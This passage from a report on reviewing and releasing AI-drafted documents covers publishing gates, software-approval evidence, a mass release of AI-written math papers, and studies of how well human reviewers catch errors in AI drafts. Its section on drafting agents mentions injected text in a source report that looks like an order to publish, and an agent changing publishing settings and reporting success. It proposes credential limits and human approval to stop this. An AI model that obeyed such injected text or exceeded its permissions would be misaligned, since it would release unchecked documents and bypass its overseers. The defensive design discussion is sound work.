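The second lapse came on 30 March, when Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding tool, through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the package contained a source map, a file that lets people recover the programmers' original code from the scrambled code of a finished program. The file exposed about 500,000 lines of that original code. Anthropic promptly removed the package, but users had already copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

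*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roy Paz, a security researcher who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If the company is right, its safeguards failed to stop the leak, which is arguably worse. Consistent with that denial, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that releasing the tool involves some manual steps and that the team got one wrong, according to DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps*. A person who forgets a manual step has not bypassed a safeguard if no program checks for that step. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, so Anthropic had a year to add such a check.

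A Word file may also contain unwanted material that a reviewer reading the visible text does not see, such as tracked changes, deleted comments, or a hidden sheet of patient data behind a chart. The barrier therefore has to check the file that will actually go out and reject anything not on a list of permitted contents.

AI also makes such lapses easier to exploit. Nolan points out that coding tools can write scripts that scan a company's files and work out its naming patterns. The program that watched for the OBR's forecast only had to keep checking one address.

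### Five states for a document

A barrier built on these lessons would keep every document in one of five states: draft, in review, approved, scheduled or released. The software would allow only certain moves between them, so a draft could not go straight to release, even if the head of the institution asked.

While the notice is a draft, the safety officer and the language model can both edit it. It is kept in a draft store on an internal network and has no public address, as in the NCSC's pipeline option. An outsider who guesses the notice's future address finds nothing, because the file is not yet on the public server.

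When the officer submits the notice for review, the system locks the text and generates the file that hospitals will receive. The head of device safety reads that file, because an editing window can hide comments or display a table differently. If she wants a change, the notice becomes a draft again.

If she approves it, the system computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, the same kind of hash that Google's engineers use to identify a software package. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and the method is designed so that nobody can in practice make two different files with the same code. The system stores the fingerprint with her name and the time. An edited file will not match that fingerprint, so her approval lapses even if nobody notices the change.

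Requiring a new approval after every edit will annoy people, because a colleague who corrects a spelling mistake at 18:00 has to find the approver again. It is still safer to keep the rule, because any program that ignores small edits would also ignore two swapped digits that turn serial number 48000 into 84000. The second approval can be quick if the system shows the approver exactly what changed since the version she read.

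The fingerprint should also cover the attachments, the list of recipients and the release time. Otherwise an employee could send the approved notice to the press list, or release it on the wrong day, with a valid approval on record. Including the time also addresses part of the NCSC's worry about wrong dates. If the approver agreed to 07:00 on Wednesday and someone schedules the notice for Tuesday, the system refuses, but it can't detect a mistake in the date she approved.

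A scheduled notice stays on the internal network. At 07:00 a release program recomputes the file's fingerprint and copies the file to the public site only if the fingerprint matches the approved one. The program should send the stored file rather than generate a new one, because many programs write the current time into each PDF, which would change the fingerprint. It then records which file went out and when.

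The design still needs to be tested from outside. The NCSC recommends testing whichever system the OBR uses and monitoring each release to detect whether the file is accessible too soon. A simple monitor is a program on an ordinary internet connection, with no login, that requests the document's future address every minute and alerts the staff if a request succeeds. Someone else was running nearly the same program against the OBR. With its own monitor, the OBR could have known of the leak by about 11:37, four minutes before the Reuters alert and when the site had far less traffic.

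Testing with the real document can leave a copy on a service like Cloudflare if the request succeeds. A better test is for staff to upload a blank page to the draft area under an invented name the day before a release, then try to open it from outside. At the OBR, this would have taken a few minutes and revealed the open folder without putting any figures at risk.

### What a drafting agent may hold

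Software agents make it more important to control who can publish. In the five-state design, only the release program has a publishing credential, the password or digital key that the public site requires before it accepts a file. The drafting agent has its own account, which can only write to the draft store and submit documents for review.

Without the credential, any attempt the agent makes to publish will be rejected by the public site. Telling the agent never to publish without permission works only if it follows that instruction every time, including when it misreads a request or when the manufacturer's report contains a sentence that looks like an order to send the notice at once.

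The agent must also be unable to approve, so it should have no access to the approver's login or browser session. She can confirm each approval with something the agent cannot operate, such as a physical security key that she has to touch. This shows that a person was present, though she may not have read the notice.

Settings need the same protection as documents. The change that exposed the OBR's forecasts may have been a well-meant attempt to let readers open PDFs in their browsers. An institution could easily give that job to a coding agent today, and the agent might find the same option, turn it on and report success. An agent that can change the release program or a folder's read permissions can in effect publish anything in the folder. Changes to those settings should require a second person's approval and a new test from outside.

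### Truth, upkeep and emergencies

The release program would have sent out the pump notice with the wrong serial number because the head of device safety had approved it. A fingerprint proves only that the text is the one she approved, not that it is true. The barrier may even do harm if readers, or the approver herself, come to assume that somebody has checked a document for accuracy because it has passed through five states.

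A technical gate also controls only the routes the institution has connected to it. Thirteen days before the Budget, the Financial Times reported that the government had dropped a plan to raise income tax rates. According to HM Treasury, a leak inquiry interviewed more than sixty ministers, advisers and officials and did not find the source. No publishing system could have prevented a conversation with a journalist. Email is easier to control. The Treasury planned to stop staff from attaching the most sensitive Budget material to messages and to limit who can print or download it. The OBR already shares forecast material internally through links, so a message forwarded by accident does not give the recipient the file. The Treasury admits that its new controls will make some work across government more onerous, and staff tend to look for ways round a system they find too onerous.

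Upkeep is a bigger problem for small institutions. Software updates can change how a barrier behaves, which is why the NCSC wanted new tests before every forecast if the OBR kept a plugin or built a pipeline. The OBR publishes two forecasts a year, so somebody could run those tests by hand. A regulator that issues thirty notices a week would have to automate the tests and then check that they still work. The OBR's non-executive directors conclude in its annual report that it is not cost-efficient for a small organisation to match the resources of those trying to get in. They also expect digital security to need more money even if the OBR uses government systems more closely. A shared platform spreads the cost, but a configuration error there could expose many institutions' drafts at once.

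Barriers can fail even when well maintained, so the institution needs a plan for when they do. The Treasury, the OBR and the Bank of England set out to agree one before the 2026 Budget. Its likely guiding principle was that a few traders should not hold information that others lack, which could mean publishing a leaked document to everyone at once. On 26 November the OBR tried to take its forecast down instead, which gave people who already had a copy an advantage over those who looked for it after 12:07.

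The hardest design problem is the emergency override. If the pump notice is ready at 02:00 and patients are at risk, but the only approver is asleep, blocking its release is dangerous. GOV.UK's publishing system allows for exceptions with a "force publish" button. But such a button means unapproved release is no longer impossible, and staff under pressure will learn that using it is faster than finding a reviewer.

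Suppose a regulator issues 1,500 notices a year and 10 of them are real emergencies. If staff use the override 150 times, one notice in ten goes out without approval, and 140 of those could have waited. Each use may look reasonable, since almost any safety notice can seem urgent to its author.

Asking for a reason, as GOV.UK does, is weak protection against this. Requiring a second person to confirm the release from their own account, such as a duty officer on call all night, would be better. Even when the override skips the wait for the usual approver, the system can fingerprint the file, record who released it, block all AI agents from using the override, and put the notice at the top of the approver's list for the morning. A manager who does not publish notices should count the overrides each month. If the number keeps rising, the regulator probably has too few reviewers, and hiring another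 would help more than making the override harder to use.

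## The case for light gates and fast correction

People who favour light gates suspect that when staff keep using the emergency override, the ordinary route is too slow. They want the normal process to be quick enough that an officer with an urgent pump notice at 02:00 has no reason to bypass it, and they accept that some errors will be released and need public correction. The idea comes from continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready to release at any moment and releasing small changes often.

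Most of the evidence comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that began in 2015 and that Google bought in 2018. Its researchers advise companies to replace outside approval with review by a close colleague, backed by automated tests and by monitoring that detects problems soon after release.

### Small batches

In many large companies, a programmer's change has to go before a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that meets to approve or reject releases. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, an article by practitioners at Google, Deutsche Bank and the software company Kosli, quotes a Morgan Stanley manager on an engineer who counted 81 steps to get approval for a single line of code.

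When approval is that burdensome, teams save up their changes and release them together. Suppose one change in 50 contains a fault that the tests miss. A team that releases every change separately has a fault in 2% of its releases, and when something breaks, it has only one change to check. A team that releases 50 changes together once a quarter has at least one fault in about 64% of its releases. It must then search 50 changes for the cause, or 1,225 pairs of changes if two of them interfered with each other. Leaving interference aside, both teams make the same number of mistakes, but the second takes longer to find each one, and its users live with the fault in the meantime.

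A board can have a similar effect on documents. If the device regulator's board met for two hours every Thursday and had thirty notices to approve, each notice would get four minutes from people who may never have worked on a ward. A notice that missed the meeting would wait a week. DORA's researchers say that software boards also cause delay, and that their members are often too far from a change to understand its consequences.

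Part of the argument does not apply to separate documents, though, because they cannot break each other the way fifty changes to one program can. A regulator can issue many notices on the same day without the one about infusion pumps affecting the one about hearing aids. Small batches help most with long documents that staff revise repeatedly, such as a hospital's prescribing manual. A reviewer can check one altered dose against its source in a few minutes, but is much more likely to miss a wrong dose when 300 altered pages arrive together once a year.

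### A colleague as the second person

Banks and other regulated companies often keep approval boards because they must separate duties, which means someone other than the author has to approve each change. DORA says a colleague on the same team can do this. The team's software records the reviewer's comments and approval, and can block any change that lacks them. An auditor can then see who wrote and who approved each change, without a meeting or a form.

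For the pump notice, the safety officer would submit the draft and another device specialist would read it alongside the manufacturer's report that morning. The officer counts as the author even though a language model wrote the sentences. Otherwise officers could approve their own notices by claiming that the model was the author, and only one person would have been involved.

The main advantage of having a close colleague review a draft is that they know the subject, but they may also share the author's assumptions. If the whole team believes that only one factory made the faulty batteries, nobody on it will ask about the second factory. Rejecting a draft is also unpleasant when the reviewer is friends with the author and has to keep working with them. Where separation of duties exists to prevent fraud, two people who have lunch together every day provide weaker protection than two who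 have never met. Peer review formally satisfies the separation rule in all these cases, so an institution has to ask what it wanted the rule to achieve.

### What DORA measured

DORA's researchers use four measures of how well a team delivers software. Lead time is how long a finished change takes to reach users, and deployment frequency is how often the team releases. Restore time is how long the team takes to get a service working again after a failure. The change fail rate is the share of releases that cause a problem someone has to fix.

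The figures come mainly from surveys in which people who work on software answer questions about their own teams. The researchers group the answers into clusters by performance and look for practices that are more common in one cluster than another.

In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that external approval of software changes was correlated with longer lead times, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with how often changes failed. They concluded that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in *Team Topologies*). DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence that formal external approval was associated with fewer failures, and found that organisations using it were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

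That last number is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. Three of the four measures are about time, so any step that makes people wait will push a team towards the bottom cluster, whether or not the step prevents errors. A ministry or a hospital cares most about the fourth measure, and on that measure the researchers found only that boards made no visible difference.

The simplest explanation is that boards approve nearly everything. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, analysed over a million software changes and found that boards approved more than 90% of the major ones they reviewed. At some firms the board did not reject a single change in 2019. Teams may prepare their work more carefully because they know a board will see it, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board does nothing. But a board that has rejected nothing in a year should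 have to justify its role.

Frequent failures may also lead teams to adopt approval boards. DORA's own guidance warns companies against responding to failures by adding approvals, which suggests that many do. If the teams that add boards are those with the least reliable systems, and their failure rate ends up ordinary, the boards may have helped. A survey that compares teams at one moment can't rule this out. A better test would randomly assign some teams to outside approval and leave the rest with peer review, but few banks would agree to take part.

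Another possibility is that boards catch some bad changes but encourage large batches that let in others, so the two effects cancel out. DORA's researchers say their data support the second effect, in which heavy approval leads to bigger batches and more failures. Some of that link may be arithmetic, because a release of 50 changes has more chances to fail than a release of one. If a board that reviews documents does good by reading them and harm by batching them, reading separate notices as they arrive might keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

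Toby Weston, who helped run the survey at Deutsche Bank, warns in the same article that experienced teams may rate themselves harshly and less mature ones too generously. His co-author Mike Long runs Kosli, which sells tools for tracking software changes, so he has a commercial interest in ending manual approval. Commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt the regulator's figures.

None of this justifies the boards. An institution that wants one should be able to name errors the board has caught. But DORA surveyed software teams, not panels that review hospital guidance, so its findings are weak evidence for abolishing such panels.

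AI does not make light gates easier to justify either. The programme's 2025 report linked greater use of AI to faster software delivery, but also to more failed changes and unplanned repairs. Its 2024 report linked AI use to the same problems and to slower delivery. These are also correlations, but they are what one would expect if teams' ability to produce code had grown faster than their ability to check it. An institution that drafts with AI behind a light gate should expect to spend more on corrections than before.

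### 722 manuscripts in a day

The largest trial of this approach on AI-drafted documents has been in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by a model it had not released. It put them on GitHub, a file-sharing site where readers can see what changed between versions. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes set procedures for revising and citing the papers. The company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release them.

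Some of the manuscripts had been checked much more rigorously than others. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, put the share at about a third in November. For the rest, a notice at the front of the repository cautions that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and nearby fields, quotes this notice and marks each group of papers that has a Lean proof.

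Such a label takes little effort to add, but few institutions use one. A ministry's web page normally looks equally official whether or not anyone has reviewed it. GOV.UK's "not reviewed" mark is an exception.

OpenAI made its first correction less than 24 hours after the release. It withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two dependent manuscripts used. OpenAI announced the withdrawals and the reason in a public change log. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues still counted three withdrawals. They also counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, which they regard as normal for mathematics at this level.

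That makes 17 known problems in four days, or roughly one for every 42 manuscripts. The true number of errors on the first day was at least that high, because the count includes only those that somebody had found.

A mathematician who had started to build on one of the withdrawn papers could look up the next day what was wrong with it, and anyone who had used a dependent paper could see that it had failed for the same reason. Judge Wingate handled his faulty order much less openly. A change log takes very little work to keep, and it would be worth having even at an institution with heavy gates, because people who relied on a document need to know which sentence was false.

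But OpenAI released all 722 manuscripts at once, the opposite of what DORA recommends. Some of them depend on others, as changes to a program do. The 62-page solution to one version of Hilbert's tenth problem, a famous question about which equations a computer can decide, relies on two other new results in the collection. Four papers cite the collection's result on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced. If OpenAI had published the underlying results first and waited a few weeks, the sign error might have been found before the two dependent papers appeared. The episode supports fast correction but provides almost no evidence for small batches.

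### Readers who knew what to look for

Fast correction worked here under unusually favorable conditions. The manuscripts had readers who could have found the sign error, whether or not one of them did. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gathered responses from mathematicians within three days of the release. One of them, Roman Sauer, recognized a technique from his paper with Sabine Braun in the solutions to two quite different problems. A reader like that is well placed to notice if a proof misuses the technique. The site's editors wanted the community's "gut feeling", so the reactions show that mathematicians paid attention to the solutions more than that they checked them, but most institutions would welcome that much attention to their documents.

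A day's exposure also did little harm. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results. Someone who relied on a withdrawn manuscript on 6 October probably lost an evening's work, but nobody had taken a pump out of service because of it.

Even so, expert readers cannot correct a document they have given up on. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. OpenAI has promised better explanations and citations in future releases, which amounts to admitting that these documents were hard to use.

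Light gates also raise a question of fairness, because the publisher does less review and readers make up the difference with their own time. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. The phrase would suit almost any document released through a light gate, since much of the checking begins after publication. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release in a statement that included the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson reports that people on social media widely mocked it. It deserves some mockery as a view of how mathematics advances, but it is right that a light gate leaves work to people who didn't ask for it.

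Mathematicians may accept that trade because they wanted the results, but a night nurse reading a safety notice has not agreed to check it for errors.

### Documents that could go out this way

An institution considering a light gate needs to know who would recognize an error in the document and what could happen before they reported it, both of which vary a great deal.

| Document | Who could recognize an error | What could happen first |
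|---|---|---|
| Technical working paper | Specialists in the field | Somebody builds on a wrong result |
| Draft guidance for consultation | Lawyers, trade bodies, charities | Little, because the guidance is not yet in force |
| Routine internal manual | Staff who use the procedure every day | Staff follow a wrong step for a few days |
| Consultancy report | Mainly the organisations it describes | Clients act on it and other writers quote it |
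| Court order | The parties' lawyers, if they have any | Somebody obeys it or loses a right |
| Benefits decision | One claimant, often without advice | The claimant misses a rent payment |
| Medical safety notice | An engineer who happens to compare serial numbers | A ward puts a faulty pump back into use |
| Military order | The few people with clearance to read it | Troops act on it within minutes |

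Working papers, consultation drafts and most routine manuals are enough like the mathematics to go out after a colleague's check, provided the institution answers complaints quickly and keeps a public or internal log. The other documents need more than a colleague's check. A court order often has highly motivated readers, but it binds people as soon as the court issues it. A benefits decision has one reader, who has every reason to look for mistakes but may not know how the office should have calculated the payment.

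The consultancy report is the easiest to misjudge because it is public and so seems to have thousands of reviewers. UBS could dispute KPMG's claim about it, but most other readers had no way to check the claim and no reason to try. Unlike the mathematicians, who could check a proof from the page alone, readers of a case study have to trust the facts or ask the company.

Proposed regulations seem well suited to a light gate. In the United States, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it adopts a final one, so outside experts see the text before anybody has to obey it. But a light gate relies on those experts' spare time, and an institution that publishes enough can use all of it up. If the Department of Transportation does publish AI-drafted proposals in large numbers, the trade bodies and safety groups that used to read proposals closely will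 only skim them.

DORA's guidance lists treating every change alike as a common mistake, because reviewers then lack time for the few changes that need concentration. A regulator following this advice could send most of its documents by a quick route and keep a slower one for the dangerous ones. If officers sort the documents themselves, those with a deadline will tend to classify a notice as routine. The outside board could instead decide which types of document must take the slower route, and every few months read a sample of what went out by the quick one, rather than giving thirty notices four minutes each. A notice telling hospitals which pumps are safe to use would need the slower route even if it were two lines long.

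## Do reviewers catch errors in AI drafts?

Human review is worth the delay only if the reviewer finds the errors. Researchers can test this by planting errors in AI output, giving it to the professionals who would normally handle it, and counting how many errors they correct. Most of these experiments involve doctors. Catch rates range from about a third to nearly nine in ten, and much of the gap may come from what the reviewers thought their task was.

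### Replies to patients

Many American health systems let patients write to their doctor through a website, and some now have a language model draft the reply. Biro and colleagues simulated this in 2025 with 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor handled 18 patient messages with a draft reply attached, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

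According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. That means seven to nine doctors sent each draft unedited, and at least four more edited it but left the error in. A supervisor who looks for unedited drafts, as California's police-report law allows, would miss the edited drafts that still contained the error.

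The study was small, and all the doctors worked from drafts, so it can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at one large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. But that system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so low use is weak evidence of vigilance. An edit doesn't prove that the doctor found the error either, as the simulation showed.

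Language models also draft consultation notes from recordings, and there is even less evidence on whether reviewers catch errors in these. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use these tools, points out that hospital studies of them measure time and workload, but not whether clinicians catch errors or review the notes at all.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a faulty text from the difficulty of the task. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors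 into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

Doctors with clean suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the altered set. This comparison understates the harm because half the suggestions in the altered set were sound. If the cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well on those with sound suggestions, the second group got only about 62% right on the three cases with wrong suggestions. Most doctors in that group still reached the correct diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion, though some may not have read it.

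Experience helps too, but experienced reviewers still miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An institution with only a few senior people should therefore give them the documents that could hurt someone, but it should still expect them to miss errors.

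The radiologists could check the machine's output only against the image and their own judgement. The head of device safety has an easier task with the pump notice if she opens the manufacturer's report, which gives the correct serial number.

These experiments probably also overstate how well reviewers would do in practice, because errors were so common. Between 22% and 50% of the items contained a planted error (in the mammogram study, 30% after the first ten). An editor at a regulator might read fifty clean notices before one with an error, and by then she would reasonably expect the next to be clean too. Better models would make errors even rarer, so reviewers would be more likely to miss those that remain.

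### Reviewers who were looking for errors

Radiologists did far better in a test by Gertz and colleagues, which *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reviews. The researchers added common mistakes, such as omissions, misspellings and mix-ups of left and right, to 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report.

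The radiologists caught more than 80% of errors, while the primary-care doctors answering patients caught 33%. This is partly because the radiologists had easier errors to find. A misspelling is visible on the page, whereas a reply that omits an urgent warning still reads well. The radiologists also had only to find mistakes, while the primary-care doctors had an inbox to clear. Nobody has tested both tasks on the same drafts with the same doctors, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters. If the task matters a lot, institutions could improve review cheaply by making it a separate job with its own time, rather than the last step of another job.

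Officers in training also compare well with the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of civilians and better calibrated in their views of AI. The paper attributes some of the difference to training, but the academy's selection of cadets may also contribute. Doing better than civilians doesn't establish what share of errors cadets would catch, and they could still miss serious ones.

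*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a third encouraging result, from a trial in real consultations where some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could do little better than chance at telling from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, and they found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. So the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments, though they were writing their own notes rather than approving a finished text.

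### Lawyers and officials

Lawyers and officials handle most of the documents this report covers, but far less is known about how often they catch errors. The evidence on lawyers is mainly a count of failures. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number rose each year despite sanctions and better models. Like Charlotin's count of court decisions, that total can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

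Courts have responded by telling lawyers to review more carefully. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, analysed all the AI rules and guidelines in the New York court system and concluded that they substitute process for evidence. The rules require careful, independent review but leave legal aid programmes to track their own error rates and judges to improvise their own tests. They can establish that a lawyer should have checked a brief, but they provide no way to tell whether such checks work.

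*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment with public-sector staff and warns against relying too much on AI for complex analysis. It supports the case for human review more than it measures how well that review works.

Legislators can ask for little when the evidence is this thin. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and wrong suggestions still made them less accurate. Awareness plainly wasn't enough to prevent this, though the training may have helped, which the trial had no untrained group to test.

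### A second checker

Institutions usually respond to a weak check by adding another. In theory, if one reader catches 80% of serious errors and a second independently catches 80% of the rest, together they catch 96%. Hospitals have relied on this reasoning for decades, often requiring two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. The evidence from hospitals doesn't cover AI text, because people write the prescriptions as well as check them, but it does show how a second check performs in practice.

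*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double-checking prevents more errors than a single check. Three of the 13 studies it covered were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule.

One reason is that the second check often depends on the first. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by reading out the drug and the dose, and the second agrees. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, calls this kind of check "performative at best". It provided the two signatures the hospital required when there weren't enough people or time for a fuller check. Some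 nurses also saw no point in checking familiar drugs, and one said of a dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

An editor reviewing the thirtieth notice in a familiar template will expect it to be correct, which is sensible and usually true.

Reviewers can miss an error even when it is spoken aloud during a check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* records 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses mentioned the wrong step to each other, but neither recognised the mistake. It is harder to concentrate during a resuscitation than in an office, but the second nurse in those 14 cases was at least presented with the error.

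Two reviewers who know about each other may also both be less careful. Suppose the regulator's editor would catch 80% of errors if she were the only reviewer. If she and a colleague each catch only 60%, together they catch 84%, a gain of four percentage points for a second salary. If each catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, which is worse than having her review alone. The second reviewer helps only if each catches more than about 55%.

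A second reader helps less if some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a 90% catch rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. One reader catches 50% overall. Two readers catch 59%, rather than the 75% expected if each had an independent 50% chance of catching every error, because the second mostly finds easy errors that the first has already found. A fluent false sentence is likely to be hard for both to catch.

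Second checks can still help. Experienced nurses catch more errors when they check separately, without sharing what they expect to find, though this takes longer and less experienced nurses seem to gain little. For documents, separate checking means the second reader gets the draft and the sources but not the first reader's comments. It would help more if the second reader also had a different job from the first. An engineer who checks the serial numbers and a nurse who checks whether the instructions make sense on a ward are less likely to miss the same things. Judge Wingate's new rule, which has a second law clerk independently review each draft, will be more useful if that clerk starts from the case record rather than from the first clerk's marked-up copy.

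### Published and still wrong

The two court drafts skipped review, but some documents have gone out through an institution's ordinary channels and still contained errors. KPMG's report on AI agents, withdrawn in June 2026, is the most useful case because somebody later counted its errors.

GPTZero examined the report's 45 references. According to InternetUA, only five correctly cited real sources. Another 28 used the names of real organisations or articles but altered titles and invented details, and 12 were too vague to check. GPTZero judged about half the report's claims to be invented or attributed to the wrong company. One passage described an Emirates chatbot called Sara that changed passengers' bookings by itself, but Sara was a 2023 mobile assistant that could not change bookings. GPTZero sells detection software, so it benefits from finding errors, but the organisations confirmed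 several of them. The Next Web reports that Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, as well as UBS and the NHS, told the Financial Times that the descriptions of their AI were wrong.

KPMG opened an investigation. Any earlier review of the report probably did not include opening the references. A reader who picked three of the 45 at random had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 28 altered ones, even without counting the vague ones. Anyone who had spent ten minutes checking them would very likely have stopped the report. KPMG's problem is therefore much easier to fix than that of Biro's doctors, who read the drafts and still missed the errors.

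Deloitte's Australian firm had a similar failure in 2025 with a report for the federal employment department on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, produced under a contract worth about A$440,000, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught these errors before the department published the report. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the problem when he saw that the report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded part of the fee.

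*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments. South Africa's is the most awkward because the document was a draft policy on AI, and people who write AI policy have more reason than most to expect invented references.

Rudge spotted the invented book because he knew the supposed author's work and the title immediately looked absurd to him, not because he was more careful than Deloitte's reviewers. Few institutions can have a reader like that check every document, but they can require their own reviewers to look things up, which needs no special knowledge.

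### Making the check easier to do than to skip

The effort required affects whether people correct an AI's errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify.

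This is the best argument for showing sources beside claims. If the pump notice gives a serial number and the matching line of the manufacturer's report appears next to it, the editor can compare the two in seconds. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a similar tool for summaries of witness testimony that flags unsupported claims and omitted facts. The approach is promising, but there is little evidence yet on how many more errors it helps reviewers catch.

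Reviewers need to see the original text of the source, not the model's account of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that an AI's explanations of its own output do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase people's trust in wrong answers. References can also increase this misplaced trust. The 45 references in KPMG's report must have made it look well researched to anyone who didn't open them. A program should therefore copy the passage directly from the stored document, so that the model cannot alter it.

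Another remedy is to have reviewers verify specific items, such as every number, name and quotation, but a checklist alone achieves little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, hospital staff found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards but completed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did.

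A reviewer can tick a box labeled "serial numbers checked" with one click, without looking at the numbers. A blank field would be harder to fake. The reviewer would have to type the last affected serial number from the manufacturer's report, without the draft notice in view, and the system would compare her entry with the notice. If she typed 84000 and the notice had 48000, the system would stop the release. She could cheat by copying the number from the draft, but that would be nearly as much trouble as doing the check. Wingate's rule about printing every cited case works the same way.

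A reviewer can also form her own view before she opens the draft. For the pump notice, she would first read the manufacturer's report and write down which pumps are affected, what can go wrong and what hospitals should do. The mammogram readers couldn't do this because they saw the suggested rating from the start. The list may be most useful for revealing what a smooth draft leaves out, such as the silent alarm that the notice never mentions. Making it might take twenty minutes for a short notice and far longer for a hundred-page report, so it makes sense only for documents that could do serious harm or for the few sentences that matter most. The case for this practice rests mostly on what is known about independent checks, so a trial with document reviewers would be well worth running.

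### Planting errors on purpose

Any institution can test its own reviewers by planting errors of known kinds in copies of finished documents, mixing the copies into the normal queue and counting how many come back corrected. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

Measuring a catch rate precisely takes more planted errors than managers may expect. If reviewers find 20 of 30 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 67%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. If they find 67 of 100, the range narrows to about 57% to 75%. A small office would need months to collect results on that many errors, and it should not compare individual reviewers based on five or six errors each.

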